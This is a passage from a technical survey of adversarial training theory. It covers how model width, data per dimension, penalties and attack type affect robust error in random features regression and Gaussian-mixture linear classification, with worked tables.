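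Hassani and Javanmard find it somewhat surprising that adversarial training does worse than predicting zero at every model size. At these radii, there was almost no room to improve on predicting zero, and any error in estimating θ adds to the risk. The rise in risk before the peak shows that adversarial training fails to find this trivial solution, as also happens in linear regression. But beyond the peak, the risk falls as training returns to that solution.

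The results for weak attacks are more informative, because a good predictor exists. In this case, extra hidden units do harm only when data is limited. With unlimited data, adversarial training finds the network with the lowest adversarial risk, and an extra unit can never raise this minimum, since its output weight can be zero. When data is limited, extra units improve the approximation of the linear rule but also make memorisation easier.

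The number of hidden units a network needs to approximate the rule depends on d, not on n. At n/d = 100, a network with p/n = 0.1 has ten hidden units per input dimension and misses only about 4 per cent of the rule's variance. Hassani and Javanmard find that the best network is underparametrised when data are plentiful, but such a network can still be many times wider than its input. Their finding means that the useful number of units grows more slowly than the training set.

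In linear regression with limited data, training at the test radius regularised too little. For wide random features networks, it can do worse than training without an attack. In the table's example, at a test radius of 0.1, an infinitely wide network has an adversarial risk of 0.82 when trained without an attack and 1.5 when trained at radius 0.1. Ordinary training is not a general defence, though. At a test radius of 1, its adversarial risk falls from 6.5 at p/n = 2 to 2.8 at infinite width, which is still nearly twice the zero predictor's.

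The missing penalty matters for the same reason. Without it, little discourages the network from memorising labels through many small output weights. A ridge penalty on θ that grows in proportion to p/d discourages memorisation again, while a wide network can still represent the linear rule and incur only a bounded penalty. In the infinitely wide limit of ordinary training, such a penalty raises the ridge penalty on the inputs above 0.36·d/n. Tuning the penalty on θ lowers the adversarial risk in the example from 0.82 to 0.81. An infinitely wide network is therefore not inherently fragile to weak attacks, even in Hassani and Javanmard's model.

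Because the true rule is linear, a network soon has all the units it needs, which favours small models. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, point out that in the proportional regime random features can express only linear functions, even if the true rule is not linear. A generic nonlinear part of the rule then acts like additional label noise. Wide networks would still end up predicting zero, because the argument for this uses only the variance of the labels. Testing whether more complicated rules favour large models therefore requires either much more data relative to the dimension or a first layer that learns.

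### Penalties, nonlinear rules and learned features

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, study the missing penalty. Kernel regression fits possibly nonlinear functions while penalising their norm in a function space, and it approximates the training of very wide networks. Zhang and Li keep the training set fixed and let the attack radius ε and the penalty λ go to zero together. The outcome depends on the ratio of λ to ε². When λ is much larger than ε², their formula reduces to ordinary kernel regression. When λ is much smaller, adversarial training gives a function that fits the labels and is flat at every training input.

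In the cases they analyse, this flat fit has a larger error on new inputs and a larger Lipschitz constant than ordinary kernel regression. It is flat in the regions covered by the training attack and steeper elsewhere. With a suitable penalty, adversarial training gives a smaller error and a smaller Lipschitz constant than ordinary kernel regression, and experiments on artificial and real data show the same pattern. These errors are for unaltered inputs, and the theory does not show how they vary with p/n. But it supports the diagnosis that wide models do badly because of adversarial training without enough regularisation.

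Early stopping can replace the penalty. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* considers nonlinear true rules in a fixed dimension d and infinitely wide networks trained on unaltered data. The best possible rate for the worst-case adversarial risk has the same form as the one Peng and Yang give for estimators that need not interpolate. A network reaches this rate if training stops at the right time, but the same network's risk diverges if it trains until it fits the noise. The result concerns only rates, so the risk can still include a large constant factor.

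High dimension can be less of an obstacle to robustness when the network learns its features. One example is a multi-index model, where the label depends on the input only through a few unknown directions, possibly in a nonlinear way. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) analyses a two-layer network that first learns these directions and then trains its output weights adversarially. Once the directions are found, the number of examples and hidden units needed for robust learning no longer depends on d. Most of the data is used to find the directions, which ordinary learning also requires, so robust learning needs little extra data. The result gives sufficient numbers of units and examples, but does not establish whether using many more units would do harm.

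Cui and colleagues show that a single gradient step on the first layer is enough to leave the random features regime. After that step, the network can learn nonlinear functions along the step's direction. They derive its exact test error in the proportional regime, but without an attacker. An exact analysis with an attacker would show directly how much of Hassani and Javanmard's result still holds when the first layer is trained.

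Two other papers prove that adversarial training can succeed in large networks. *On achieving optimal adversarial test error* shows that, under idealised conditions, adversarial training can reach the best possible adversarial test error for networks that stay close to their initial weights. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under an assumption about the data distribution, an adversarially trained network that interpolates noisy data still generalises well under attack. Both papers concern classification, where shrinking the output towards zero doesn't change the predicted label. They don't contradict the regression result, but they rule out a general law that large adversarially trained networks must fail.

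### Ordinary training with noisy labels

The table's first two columns of risks describe ordinary training. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) studies this case for a wide range of activation functions. It measures fragility by the root-mean-square length of the gradient over fresh inputs, which is √L in the notation used here. This average reflects typical inputs, whereas a Lipschitz constant can be huge because of a tiny region that test inputs almost never reach.

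Dohmatob studies inputs of length 1 with noisy labels. For random features with p proportional to d, any model of a certain kind that fits the training data well below the noise level has an average gradient of at least order √n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound applies to ridge regression and the minimum-norm fit. The minimum-norm fit attains it except at p = n, where its gradient is larger. The same order holds for infinitely wide networks when d exceeds n.

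For inputs of length √d, as in Hassani and Javanmard's model, √n becomes √(n/d), which does not depend on p. In the table, the average gradient of the minimum-norm fits has length 1.5 at p/n = 2 and 1.0 at p/n = 10, and it levels off at 0.95 as p/n grows. Greater width removes the excess near the interpolation threshold but can't bring these fits' gradient to zero. The bound doesn't cover the smallest-gradient fits, whose gradient does go to zero.

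The bound therefore means that a fit to noisy labels needs a certain steepness, and that extra random features do not remove this need. It doesn't imply that larger networks are more fragile under ordinary training. In the table, adversarial risk falls with size mainly because standard risk falls.

Dohmatob also considered the neural tangent model, which approximates the training of the hidden weights by a linear model. A network with k hidden units has k·d fitted parameters, and the lower bound on the gradient is √(n/k), which falls as the network gets wider. This is weak evidence that width helps, because the gradient itself may not fall with the bound. At infinite width, the bound is again √n when d exceeds n.

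In Dohmatob's experiments, the average gradient had the same peaks as the test error. For random features, the theory predicts the peak at n = p but does not explain another at n = d. More label noise made the peaks higher. A ridge penalty lowered the gradient and removed the peaks.

### Ordinary training with unlimited data

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, study a noiseless setting with unlimited training examples. The true rule is quadratic, f*(x) = xᵀBx minus its mean. The only sizes left to vary are the width p and the input dimension d, and "overparametrised" here means that p exceeds d. They divide the model's test error by the variance of the true rule, and the model's mean squared gradient by the true rule's mean squared gradient.

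When all hidden weights are trained and the activation is quadratic, the network learns the best rank-p approximation to B. Its normalised test error and normalised squared gradient then always add up to 1. If B is the identity matrix, both are 0.5 at p = d/2. At p = d the network has learned the rule exactly, so the error is 0 and the squared gradient is 1.

As the width of a random features model tends to infinity, its test error tends to 1 − α² and its squared gradient to α², so the two again sum to 1. Here α measures how closely the distribution of the hidden weights matches B. When the match is poor, the model learns little of the rule, so its gradient stays small however wide it is. For the neural tangent model, the sum is 1 when B is proportional to the identity.

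Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a trade-off in which robustness can only get worse when test error improves. That is correct on their measure, but the measure also counts the zero predictor as perfectly robust, which satisfies the sum with a test error of 1 and a gradient of 0. A wider network becomes less robust in this sense only because its gradient approaches that of the target function. Its adversarial risk falls for very small attacks, where the lower test error matters more, and rises for strong ones, where the steeper gradient matters more. Because the setting has no noise and unlimited data, overfitting cannot explain this part of the trade-off.

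Dohmatob and Bietti also identify a loss of robustness that training could avoid. In lazy training, the hidden weights move so little that the network's random initial function remains part of the trained one. With unlimited data, this doesn't change the test error, because training compensates for the initial function's effect on predictions, though only in the limit they analyse. The mean squared gradient, however, increases by exactly that of the initial function. In experiments with d = 450, widths from 10 to 1,500 and a million training examples, a large random initialisation made the network clearly less robust, while a small one had little effect.

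## Linear classification with Gaussian data

In regression, shrinking a model's parameters can limit the damage from an attack, and under strong attacks the zero predictor outperformed every other model. Shrinking β does not help a linear classifier, because its standard and robust errors depend only on the direction of β.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derived exact errors for a Gaussian mixture. Each label y is +1 or −1, and each input is yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance one in every coordinate, so the two classes form clouds centred at μ and −μ. A classifier withstands the attack on a test input if y·(x·β) exceeds ε‖β‖*, where ‖β‖* is again the dual norm. With ‖β‖ for the Euclidean length and Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, the robust error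 is

Φ((ε‖β‖* − μ·β)/‖β‖).

For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is the Euclidean length, and the robust error simplifies to Φ(ε − c‖μ‖), where c is the cosine of the angle between β and μ. Model size, training method and amount of data can affect the robust error only through c, so anything that lowers the standard error, Φ(−c‖μ‖), also lowers the robust error.

The examples below use equally likely classes, ‖μ‖ = 1 and an ℓ2 test radius of 0.5. A classifier that points exactly along μ has a standard error of 15.9 per cent and a robust error of 30.9 per cent. A rule that always predicts +1, the counterpart of the zero predictor, has a standard and robust error of 50 per cent.

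### Robust separability

A classifier fits its training data exactly if it labels every example correctly. A training set is robustly separable at radius ε if some β does this even under attack, meaning that y·(x·β) > ε‖β‖* for every example. Scaling up this β then drives the adversarial training loss to zero, and the direction found by gradient descent converges to the robust max-margin classifier. Donhauser and colleagues also observed this convergence in their experiments. If no such β exists, the loss has a finite minimum and some training examples remain misclassified under attack.

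Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved that the change between these two cases is abrupt. In the proportional limit there is a threshold for n/d below which the data are almost certainly robustly separable and above which they almost certainly are not. For ℓ2 attacks the threshold is

max over c of (1 − c²)/E[(g + ε − c‖μ‖)₊²],

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. A larger ε increases the denominator, so the threshold falls as the attack gets stronger. With ‖μ‖ = 1 it is 3.7 examples per parameter without an attack, 1.5 at ε = 0.5 and 0.7 at ε = 1. A model that must fit attacked data therefore needs more parameters per example.

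In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) conjectured that such a threshold also exists for generalised linear models. In these models the inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution and the label depends, possibly with some randomness, on x·β₀.

### How the attack must scale with dimension

For a classifier of Euclidean length 1, y·(x·β) is typically of order one, however large d is. The attack subtracts ε‖β‖* from this, and the problem is nontrivial only if the amount subtracted is also of order one. Under an ℓ2 attack that amount equals ε, so the radius ε stays constant as d grows. Under an ℓ∞ attack, ‖β‖* is the ℓ1 norm, which is of order √d when β has many entries of similar size, so ε must shrink like 1/√d.

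Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive nearly the same rule for ε from the data. They set ε to a constant multiple of the norm of μ, because an attacker who can shift every input by μ towards the other class makes the two classes identical. For ℓ∞ attacks they use 1/√d instead of the norm, since the largest entry of a random μ shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√d.

### Robust error as n/d changes

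Both analyses use the CGMT and allow any convex decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·(x·β)). In Taheri and colleagues' figures, which use the hinge loss with a very small ridge penalty, standard and robust error both fall as n/d grows, especially sharply just after the data stop being robustly separable. For large n/d, the robust error approaches the lowest that any classifier can achieve. They prove this for ℓ2 attacks with training and test radii up to ‖μ‖. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that standard accuracy always falls as d/n rises, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and that robust accuracy must also fall for ℓ2 attacks.

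The equations give the values below. The margin is the largest ℓ2 radius at which the training set is still robustly separable. The last column is for a much simpler rule that sets β to the average of y·x over the training examples.

| p/n | Margin | Max-margin, standard error | Max-margin, robust error | Class average, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0 | 27.1% | 45.6% | 34.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 28.2% | 46.9% | 37.6% |
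| 1 | 0.77 | 29.8% | 48.8% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 32.0% | 51.3% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 3.15 | 38.7% | 58.5% | 57.9% |

The robust error of the max-margin classifier rises steadily with p/n. It exceeds 50 per cent from about p/n = 1.4, so always predicting +1 would give a lower error.

Neither study finds double descent, and Taheri and colleagues link its absence to the decreasing loss. The peak at p = n comes from the squared loss, which penalises any difference between a prediction and its label, whereas a decreasing loss only requires predictions to be on the correct side of the boundary.

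### Why a larger training radius can help

For ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training does not change the final direction as long as the training radius is below the margin. The attack lowers every example's margin by the same amount, ε‖β‖, so the direction with the largest worst-case margin stays the same. So at p/n = 2, training against an attack of radius 1 gives the same classifier as training without an attack.

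Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that, above the margin, ℓ2 adversarial training improves standard accuracy and hence robust accuracy. This happens because the fitted β turns towards the class average. As the training radius grows, β gets shorter, and for a very short β the loss is almost linear in y·(x·β), so minimising it gives nearly the direction of the class average. This continues until the radius reaches the length of the class average, √(1 + p/n) in the example, where β becomes zero and the classifier is undefined.

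At p/n = 1, raising the training radius from 0.77 to just under 1.41 lowers the robust error from 48.8 to 41.8 per cent, even though both radii exceed the test radius of 0.5. Taheri and colleagues also observe that a larger ℓ2 training radius always helps for this mixture. As in linear regression with limited data, training at the test radius regularises too little.

ℓ∞ attacks behave differently. While the data are robustly separable, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Once they are not, standard accuracy first rises with the training radius and then falls. Taheri and colleagues find that the best radius for robust error is finite, usually larger than the test radius, and smaller when there is more data.

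### Directions that can be defended at no cost

In the mixture, the noise and the attack are the same in all directions. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the features into blocks that differ in variance, in how much they matter for the label, and in how far the attacker can move them. The labels follow a generalised linear model with optional noise. A block is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the attack.

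The robust error is the sum of the standard error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but the attacker can flip. The effect of adversarial training depends on how the attackable directions lie relative to the true vector β₀. If the attack acts mainly in directions orthogonal to β₀, a large enough training radius removes the boundary error, leaving only the standard error. Weight in these directions contributes nothing to accuracy, so training can suppress it without reducing accuracy. If the attack acts mainly along β₀, suppressing the weight also discards information about the label, and robust error is lowest at one particular training radius.

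A two-feature example shows the trade-off between standard and robust error. The label is the sign of x₁ + x₂, where x₁ has standard deviation 1 and x₂ has standard deviation 0.2, and the attacker can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.2. The true rule has zero standard error and a robust error of 21.8 per cent. Ignoring x₂ raises the standard error to 6.3 per cent but lowers the robust error to 17.1 per cent, because although x₂ helps predict the label, the attacker can move it by a full standard deviation.

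With a single type of feature, there is no such choice between features. Tanner and colleagues prove that for large n/d, adversarial training at any radius changes the standard and robust errors by at most a constant times d/n, and all the classifiers converge to the same direction. With two types of feature, extra protection for the vulnerable ones raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error, even with unlimited data. Under their conditions on the two types, it also lowers the robust error whenever the test attack is weak enough. Protecting all features equally also works well in their experiments, because it affects the vulnerable features most.

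This matters for large models because fitting them to limited data puts weight in useless directions. At p/n = 10 in the mixture example, about 92 per cent of the squared length of the max-margin β comes from its component orthogonal to μ. Training can't remove this weight selectively, because the attack is equally strong in every direction and the direction of μ is unknown.

### Choosing the norm of the penalty

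Tanner and colleagues, like Taheri and colleagues, use a ridge penalty. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) compare ridge with other penalties for Gaussian inputs and labels from a generalised linear model. Each penalty is λ times the sum of |βⱼ|^r, so r = 2 is ridge and r = 1 penalises the ℓ1 norm, the dual norm for ℓ∞ attacks. They tune λ separately for each r.

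Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty gives a lower robust error than ridge when n/d is small and the attack is strong. The advantage comes from the boundary error, which goes to zero as n/d goes to zero only with the ℓ1 penalty (r = 1). Sparsity helps to explain this. With r = 1, both the attack and the penalty depend on β only through its ℓ1 norm, so training picks the β with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those giving the same n training predictions. Such a β needs at most n nonzero entries, so its ℓ1 norm is at most √n times its Euclidean length. An attack whose radius shrinks like 1/√d therefore has an effect, relative to the length of β, of order at most √(n/d).

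A general bound in the same paper, on the gap between robust test error and a measure of robust training error, leads to a similar conclusion. One term in the bound is proportional to ε/√n times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows. This term is large when data are scarce and the attack is strong, and penalising the dual norm controls it directly.

At very small n/d, however, the classifier has learned almost nothing, and its standard error is close to 50 per cent with any penalty. The ℓ1 penalty then mainly prevents the robust error from rising above 50 per cent. The results at n/d = 1 are more useful. There, the best r moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack gets stronger, so the best penalty at intermediate strengths lies between ridge and ℓ1. For attacks that are stronger in some directions than in others, Vilucchio and colleagues again find the dual norm best, by a margin that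 grows with ε.

### When adversarial training raises the robust error

Adversarial training can also give a higher adversarial test error than ordinary training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a mixture in which only the first coordinate carries information. That coordinate equals y·r/2, where y is the label and r is the distance between the classes, and the other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the true rule still classifies every point correctly. There are fewer than d − 1 training examples, and training finds the robust max-margin classifier.

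Let γ be the largest margin with which the noise coordinates alone can separate the training labels. It is roughly √(d/n) when the noise has variance one and d is much larger than n. Training at radius ε′ moves every example closer to the boundary along the first coordinate, which leaves a margin of r/2 − ε′ there. The max-margin classifier weights the first coordinate and the best noise direction in the ratio (r/2 − ε′) to γ. Its robust error at test radius ε is therefore

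Φ(−(r/2 − ε)(r/2 − ε′)/γ),

which increases with ε′. With d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12 and a test radius of 4.5, the robust error is about 2 per cent after ordinary training and 30 per cent after training at the test radius. The attack makes the true feature look weak in the training data, and so the classifier relies on memorised noise instead.

The gap between the two training methods widens as d/n grows, then narrows because ordinary training also fails to find the signal. Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to ℓ1 attacks with a radius below r/2, for which the worst perturbation also falls on the first coordinate. The theorem doesn't cover ℓ2 attacks, which leave the max-margin direction unchanged. Adversarial training also gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 images, with attacks that black out a 2 × 2 pixel square, but a lower robust error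 when trained on more images.

### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) showed in *The curious case of adversarially robust models* that more training data can help, hurt or produce a double descent, depending on the strength of the attack. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi point out that the paper uses a Gaussian mixture with a linear loss, −y·(x·β), and doesn't focus on the proportional regime.

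With the linear loss, a simple example shows how more training data can increase the loss on unaltered test inputs. Suppose that every parameter must lie between −1 and 1 and that training uses an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε. The best βⱼ is then the sign of the average of y·xⱼ if that average exceeds ε in absolute value, and zero otherwise. Let μⱼ = 1, the noise variance be 1 and ε = 1.5. With one example, the average often exceeds 1.5 in absolute value by chance, usually with the correct sign, and the expected value of βⱼ is 0.30. This falls to 0.16 with 4 examples and to 0.02 with 16, so the test loss rises.

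When ε is larger than μⱼ, the attacker can shift the centre of each class past the midpoint between the two. The optimal weight in the training problem is then zero, and more data only helps the learner find it. When ε is smaller than μⱼ, more data always helps. If ε is larger than μⱼ for some coordinates and smaller for others, the loss can fall, rise and fall again as data is added. The harm from more data therefore depends on a strong attack, a linear loss and an error measured without the attack, and it doesn't contradict the falling robust error that Taheri and colleagues report.

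### Model size and difficulty in one ratio

As in plain linear regression, model size and the difficulty of the problem change together along the curves against d/n, so their effects can't be separated. In the mixture, each added parameter adds a noise coordinate while the distance between the classes stays the same, which makes the direction of μ harder for any learner to estimate.

The class average can be used to measure this difficulty because, if μ is equally likely to point in any direction, no linear classifier has a lower expected ℓ2 robust error. Its robust error still rises from 34.9 per cent at p/n = 0.27 to 57.9 per cent at p/n = 10, entirely because there are fewer data per dimension. The max-margin classifier has a higher robust error because it fits the training set exactly. The difference is 10.7 percentage points at p/n = 0.27, where the data are only just separable, and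 0.6 points at p/n = 10. In this example, robust error is therefore highest for the largest models, but a better training method could reduce it least there.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi mention a design that would separate the two effects better, in which the data have a given number of coordinates and the learner sees only some of them. Without an attacker, classification in this design does show double descent. They say their method could also handle an attacker, but they did not pursue that case.

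## Classification from latent variables, with attacks that preserve the label

The robust error used so far for classifiers compares the model's prediction on an altered input with the label of the original input. That comparison is fair only if the attack preserves the correct label. Vilucchio and colleagues separate label-preserving attacks from attacks that change the correct label, and ask which kind of vulnerability grows when a model gets more features.

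Suppose the inputs have two independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance one, the true label is the sign of x₁, and the model predicts the sign of 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. For the input (0.2, 0.3), the true label and the prediction are both +1. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 0.4 can move this input to (−0.12, 0.06), where the model predicts −1. The true label there is also −1, so the prediction is correct, but robust error counts it as a mistake because it uses the original label. Even the true rule has a robust error of 38 per cent at ε = 0.5, because that share of inputs lies within 0.5 of the true boundary.

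In the regression problem without label noise, Donhauser and colleagues avoided this by allowing only perturbations δ orthogonal to the true vector β₀. Vilucchio and colleagues impose the same restriction on classification. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but not the true score x·β₀. Since this score is linear in x, a consistent attack must satisfy δ·β₀ = 0. If the label depends randomly on the score, a consistent attack leaves the probability of each label unchanged.

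### Three error measures

Vilucchio and colleagues compare three measures:

- Robust error is the share of test inputs for which some perturbation of size at most ε gives a prediction that differs from the original label.
- Consistent robust error is the same share when the attacker may use only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged.
- Consistent boundary error is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack and that a consistent attack can flip.

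Consistent boundary error is the boundary error of Tanner and colleagues with a restricted attacker. It can't exceed consistent robust error, which in turn can't exceed robust error. An attacker may also leave the input as it is, so consistent robust error includes every input that the model gets wrong anyway:

consistent robust error = standard error + consistent boundary error.

Under this identity, a larger model can do better on one measure and worse on another. The consistent robust error falls if extra features lower the standard error by more than they raise the boundary error.

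For the two-dimensional model at ε = 0.5, the standard error is 20.5 per cent and the consistent boundary error is 13.6 per cent. Together they give a consistent robust error of 34.1 per cent. The robust error is 44.4 per cent.

To count as consistent, an attack must preserve the true score as well as the true label. At the input (1, −0.5), the model's score is 0.5, and a move of length 0.5 to (0.6, −0.8) brings it to zero. A slightly longer move flips the prediction while x₁ stays positive, so the true label is unchanged, but the move is inconsistent because it changes the true score. Vilucchio and colleagues note that their measures are therefore lower bounds on the error that label-preserving attacks can cause, with robust error as an upper bound. In this example, the lower bound is 34.1 per cent. Allowing any perturbation that preserves the sign of x₁ raises the error to 43.1 per cent,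 and also allowing perturbations that cross the true boundary raises it only to the upper bound of 44.4 per cent.

### When a consistent attack exists

Split the model's vector β into a multiple of β₀ and a remainder β⊥ orthogonal to β₀. A consistent perturbation has no component along β₀, so it changes the model's score by δ·β⊥. Under an ℓ2 attack, the largest possible change is ε‖β⊥‖, with δ pointing along β⊥ or against it. To flip the prediction, this change has to outweigh the margin |x·β|, so a consistent attack exists when

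ε‖β⊥‖ ≥ |x·β|.

(At equality the attack only brings the score to zero, and equality has probability zero for Gaussian inputs.) An unrestricted attack needs ε‖β‖ ≥ |x·β|. The model above has ‖β‖ = 1 and ‖β⊥‖ = 0.6. At the input (1, −0.5), where the margin is 0.5, an unrestricted attack needs a radius of 0.5 and a consistent attack needs a radius of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. If a model points exactly along β₀, then β⊥ = 0 and no consistent attack can flip its prediction at any radius.

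For other norms, the condition replaces the orthogonal remainder with the distance, in the dual norm, from β to the line through β₀. A consistent attacker gets the same effect from β as from β − μβ₀ for any number μ, because δ·β₀ = 0. Hölder's inequality limits that effect to ε times the dual norm of β − μβ₀, and Vilucchio and colleagues show that the attacker can reach the smallest of these limits, which is ε times the distance. Penalising the dual norm of β keeps this distance small, which is another reason to use the penalties recommended in Vilucchio and colleagues' work on regularisation.

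With Gaussian inputs the condition gives a probability. The score x·β is Gaussian with some standard deviation s, so a consistent ℓ2 attack exists for a share

2Φ(ε‖β⊥‖/s) − 1

of all inputs, where Φ is again the standard Gaussian distribution function. At ε = 0.5 this is 23.6 per cent for the two-dimensional model, compared with 38.3 per cent for unrestricted attacks. These shares include inputs that the model gets wrong before the attack.

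If labels contain no noise, a consistent attack of radius ε causes exactly the same error as an unrestricted attack of radius ρε, where ρ is the distance just described divided by the dual norm of β. Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that consistent robust error is at least ρ times robust error. So a model can have very low consistent robust error and high robust error only if it points almost exactly along the true vector.

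Vulnerability also depends on the variance of the input directions. If x₂ had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the attacker could change the score by as much as before, but the score would vary less between inputs. A consistent attack would then exist for 29.2 per cent of inputs instead of 23.6 per cent. Vilucchio and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs whose variances decay as a power law. If two models have the same correlation with the truth and the same amount of misplaced weight, the one with that weight in low-variance directions is more vulnerable. The same weakness makes benign overfitting harmful under attack.

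For trained classifiers without latent variables, Vilucchio and colleagues combine the existence condition with the limits for a fitted vector from the same work on regularisation. In the proportional regime with a ridge penalty, the length of β and its correlation with β₀ determine all three errors. The choice of attack norm makes little difference. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts each coordinate by at most ε/√d has the same effect as an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.80ε, because the entries of β⊥ look Gaussian. All three errors fall as n/d grows, and consistent robust error falls faster than robust error. More data turns β towards β₀ and so shrinks β⊥, but it can't protect inputs close to the true boundary from an unrestricted attacker.

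### Latent variables and the attacker's access

In that setting, adding a parameter again means adding an input coordinate. To vary the number of features separately, Vilucchio and colleagues use the latent variable model, in which the learner sees p noisy features x = Wz + u of d latent variables z. The label now depends on the true score z·β₀. For p ≥ d, W has the same form as in Ribeiro and Schön's regression version. If z and u have independent coordinates of variance one, combining all the features then recovers each latent variable with noise variance d/p. For p < d, the learner sees noisy versions of only p of the latent variables.

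The attacker here alters z at test time, so a perturbation δ changes the features by Wδ, whereas Ribeiro and Schön's attacker alters the features directly. Training uses attacks on the observed features because the learner never sees z. Tuning the training radius therefore serves more to regularise the classifier than to prepare it for the attack used in testing.

A fitted vector β with p entries responds to the latent variables through Wᵀβ. A consistent ℓ2 attack therefore exists when

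ε‖(Wᵀβ)⊥‖ ≥ |x·β|.

The left side does not depend on any part of β that is orthogonal to the columns of W. When p exceeds d, there are p − d such directions, and an attacker who controls only z cannot use them. Weight in these directions still multiplies the feature noise, so it adds to the typical size of the score on the right. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that putting much of β's length in these directions can reduce the number of consistent attacks, and they compare this to the conditions for benign overfitting.

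The protection comes with lower accuracy, because the score is then largely noise. It also fades as features are added. For the class average with two training examples per latent variable, at p = 5d, the directions that W doesn't reach hold about 24 per cent of the squared length of β but contribute only 5 per cent of the variance of the score. For much larger p, they hold about 31 per cent of the squared length and contribute almost nothing to the variance. The weight that extra features take up from fitted noise then does no harm, but it no longer protects the model.

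### Errors as features are added

Vilucchio and colleagues use the CGMT to derive the limiting errors of adversarially trained classifiers in this model, and simulations with 500 latent variables match the formulas. They tune the training radius and the ridge penalty so that a poor choice of either doesn't distort the comparison between sizes. As p/n increases over the range they plot, robust error and consistent boundary error rise slightly, while consistent robust error falls. The fall is steeper when there are more training examples per latent variable.

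They attribute the fall to better standard accuracy. Extra features let the model classify more inputs correctly, and these gains outweigh the larger share of correct predictions that an attacker can flip. At any number of features, more data lowers all three errors, but the best number of features depends on the amount of data.

The class average shows how this happens, because its errors have an explicit form. It is the classifier that training approaches as the ridge penalty becomes very large. For labels without noise and p ≥ d, let

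T = 2/π + d/n + (d/p)·(2/π + 3d/n).

The model's score and the true score then have a correlation of √((2/π)/T). A consistent ℓ2 attack of radius ε can shift the model's score by

ε·√((d/n)(1 + d/p)/T)

of its standard deviations. For an unrestricted attack, the numerator also includes 2/π. As p grows, the correlation rises and so do both shifts. With few features, a large part of the score is feature noise, which an attacker on z can't control. Additional features average this noise away, which makes the classifier more accurate and also more responsive to z.

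With n/d = 2 and ε = 1, the errors are:

| p/n | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 23.2% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| 1 | 31.9% | 25.1% | 57.1% | 65.9% |
| 2.5 | 28.0% | 27.7% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 30.2% | 54.8% | 69.3% |
| infinite | 23.1% | 31.4% | 54.5% | 70.1% |

All three measures of attacked error move in the directions Vilucchio and colleagues report. But at this radius every classifier in the table does worse than a rule that always predicts +1, which has a robust error and a consistent robust error of 50 per cent and a boundary error of zero.

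At ε = 0.5 the classifier is useful, and the results favour larger models more. As the model grows from p/n = 0.5 to infinitely many features, the consistent robust error falls from 46.9 to 38.0 per cent, and the robust error now also falls, from 50.2 to 46.3 per cent. Only the boundary error still rises, from 11.5 to 14.9 per cent. That rise is weak evidence that the model has become worse, because a model that makes more correct predictions has more that an attack can change.

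In this example, whether extra features help against strong label-preserving attacks depends on whether the attacker may change the true score. The consistent robust error in the table, whose strict definition forbids such changes, falls at ε = 1 as features are added. If the attacker may instead use any perturbation that preserves the sign of the true score, the error at ε = 1 rises from 64.0 to 67.8 per cent. At ε = 0.5 it still falls, from 49.9 to 45.4 per cent.

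### Extreme overparametrisation

The revised version of the paper, published at the ICML conference in 2026, adds a result about what happens when p is far larger than n and d. According to Vilucchio and colleagues, the two consistent measures then reverse direction. Their proposition covers ℓ2 attacks, the logistic loss and labels without noise, with n/d and ε constant and with bounded values for the penalty and the training radius. They expand the limiting equations in powers of √(d/p) and obtain, up to terms of order d/p,

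consistent robust error ≈ Φ(ε) − (a/π)·e^(−ε²/2)·√(d/p),

consistent boundary error ≈ Φ(ε) − ½ + (a/π)·(1 − e^(−ε²/2))·√(d/p),

where a is a positive constant that depends on n/d and the penalty. The corrections shrink as p grows. Consistent robust error therefore rises towards Φ(ε), and consistent boundary error falls towards Φ(ε) − ½, the opposite of their movements in the plotted range.

By these formulas, the changes are small. With ε = 0.5 and a = 0.75 (the value for the class average at n/d = 2), doubling the number of features from 100 to 200 per latent variable raises the consistent robust error by about 0.6 percentage points and lowers the boundary error by less than 0.1. The changes shrink with every further doubling.

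Subtracting one formula from the other gives a standard error of ½ − (a/π)·√(d/p), which rises to 50 per cent as features are added. This follows from a step in the proof where the correlation between the model's score and the true score falls to zero at the rate √(d/p).

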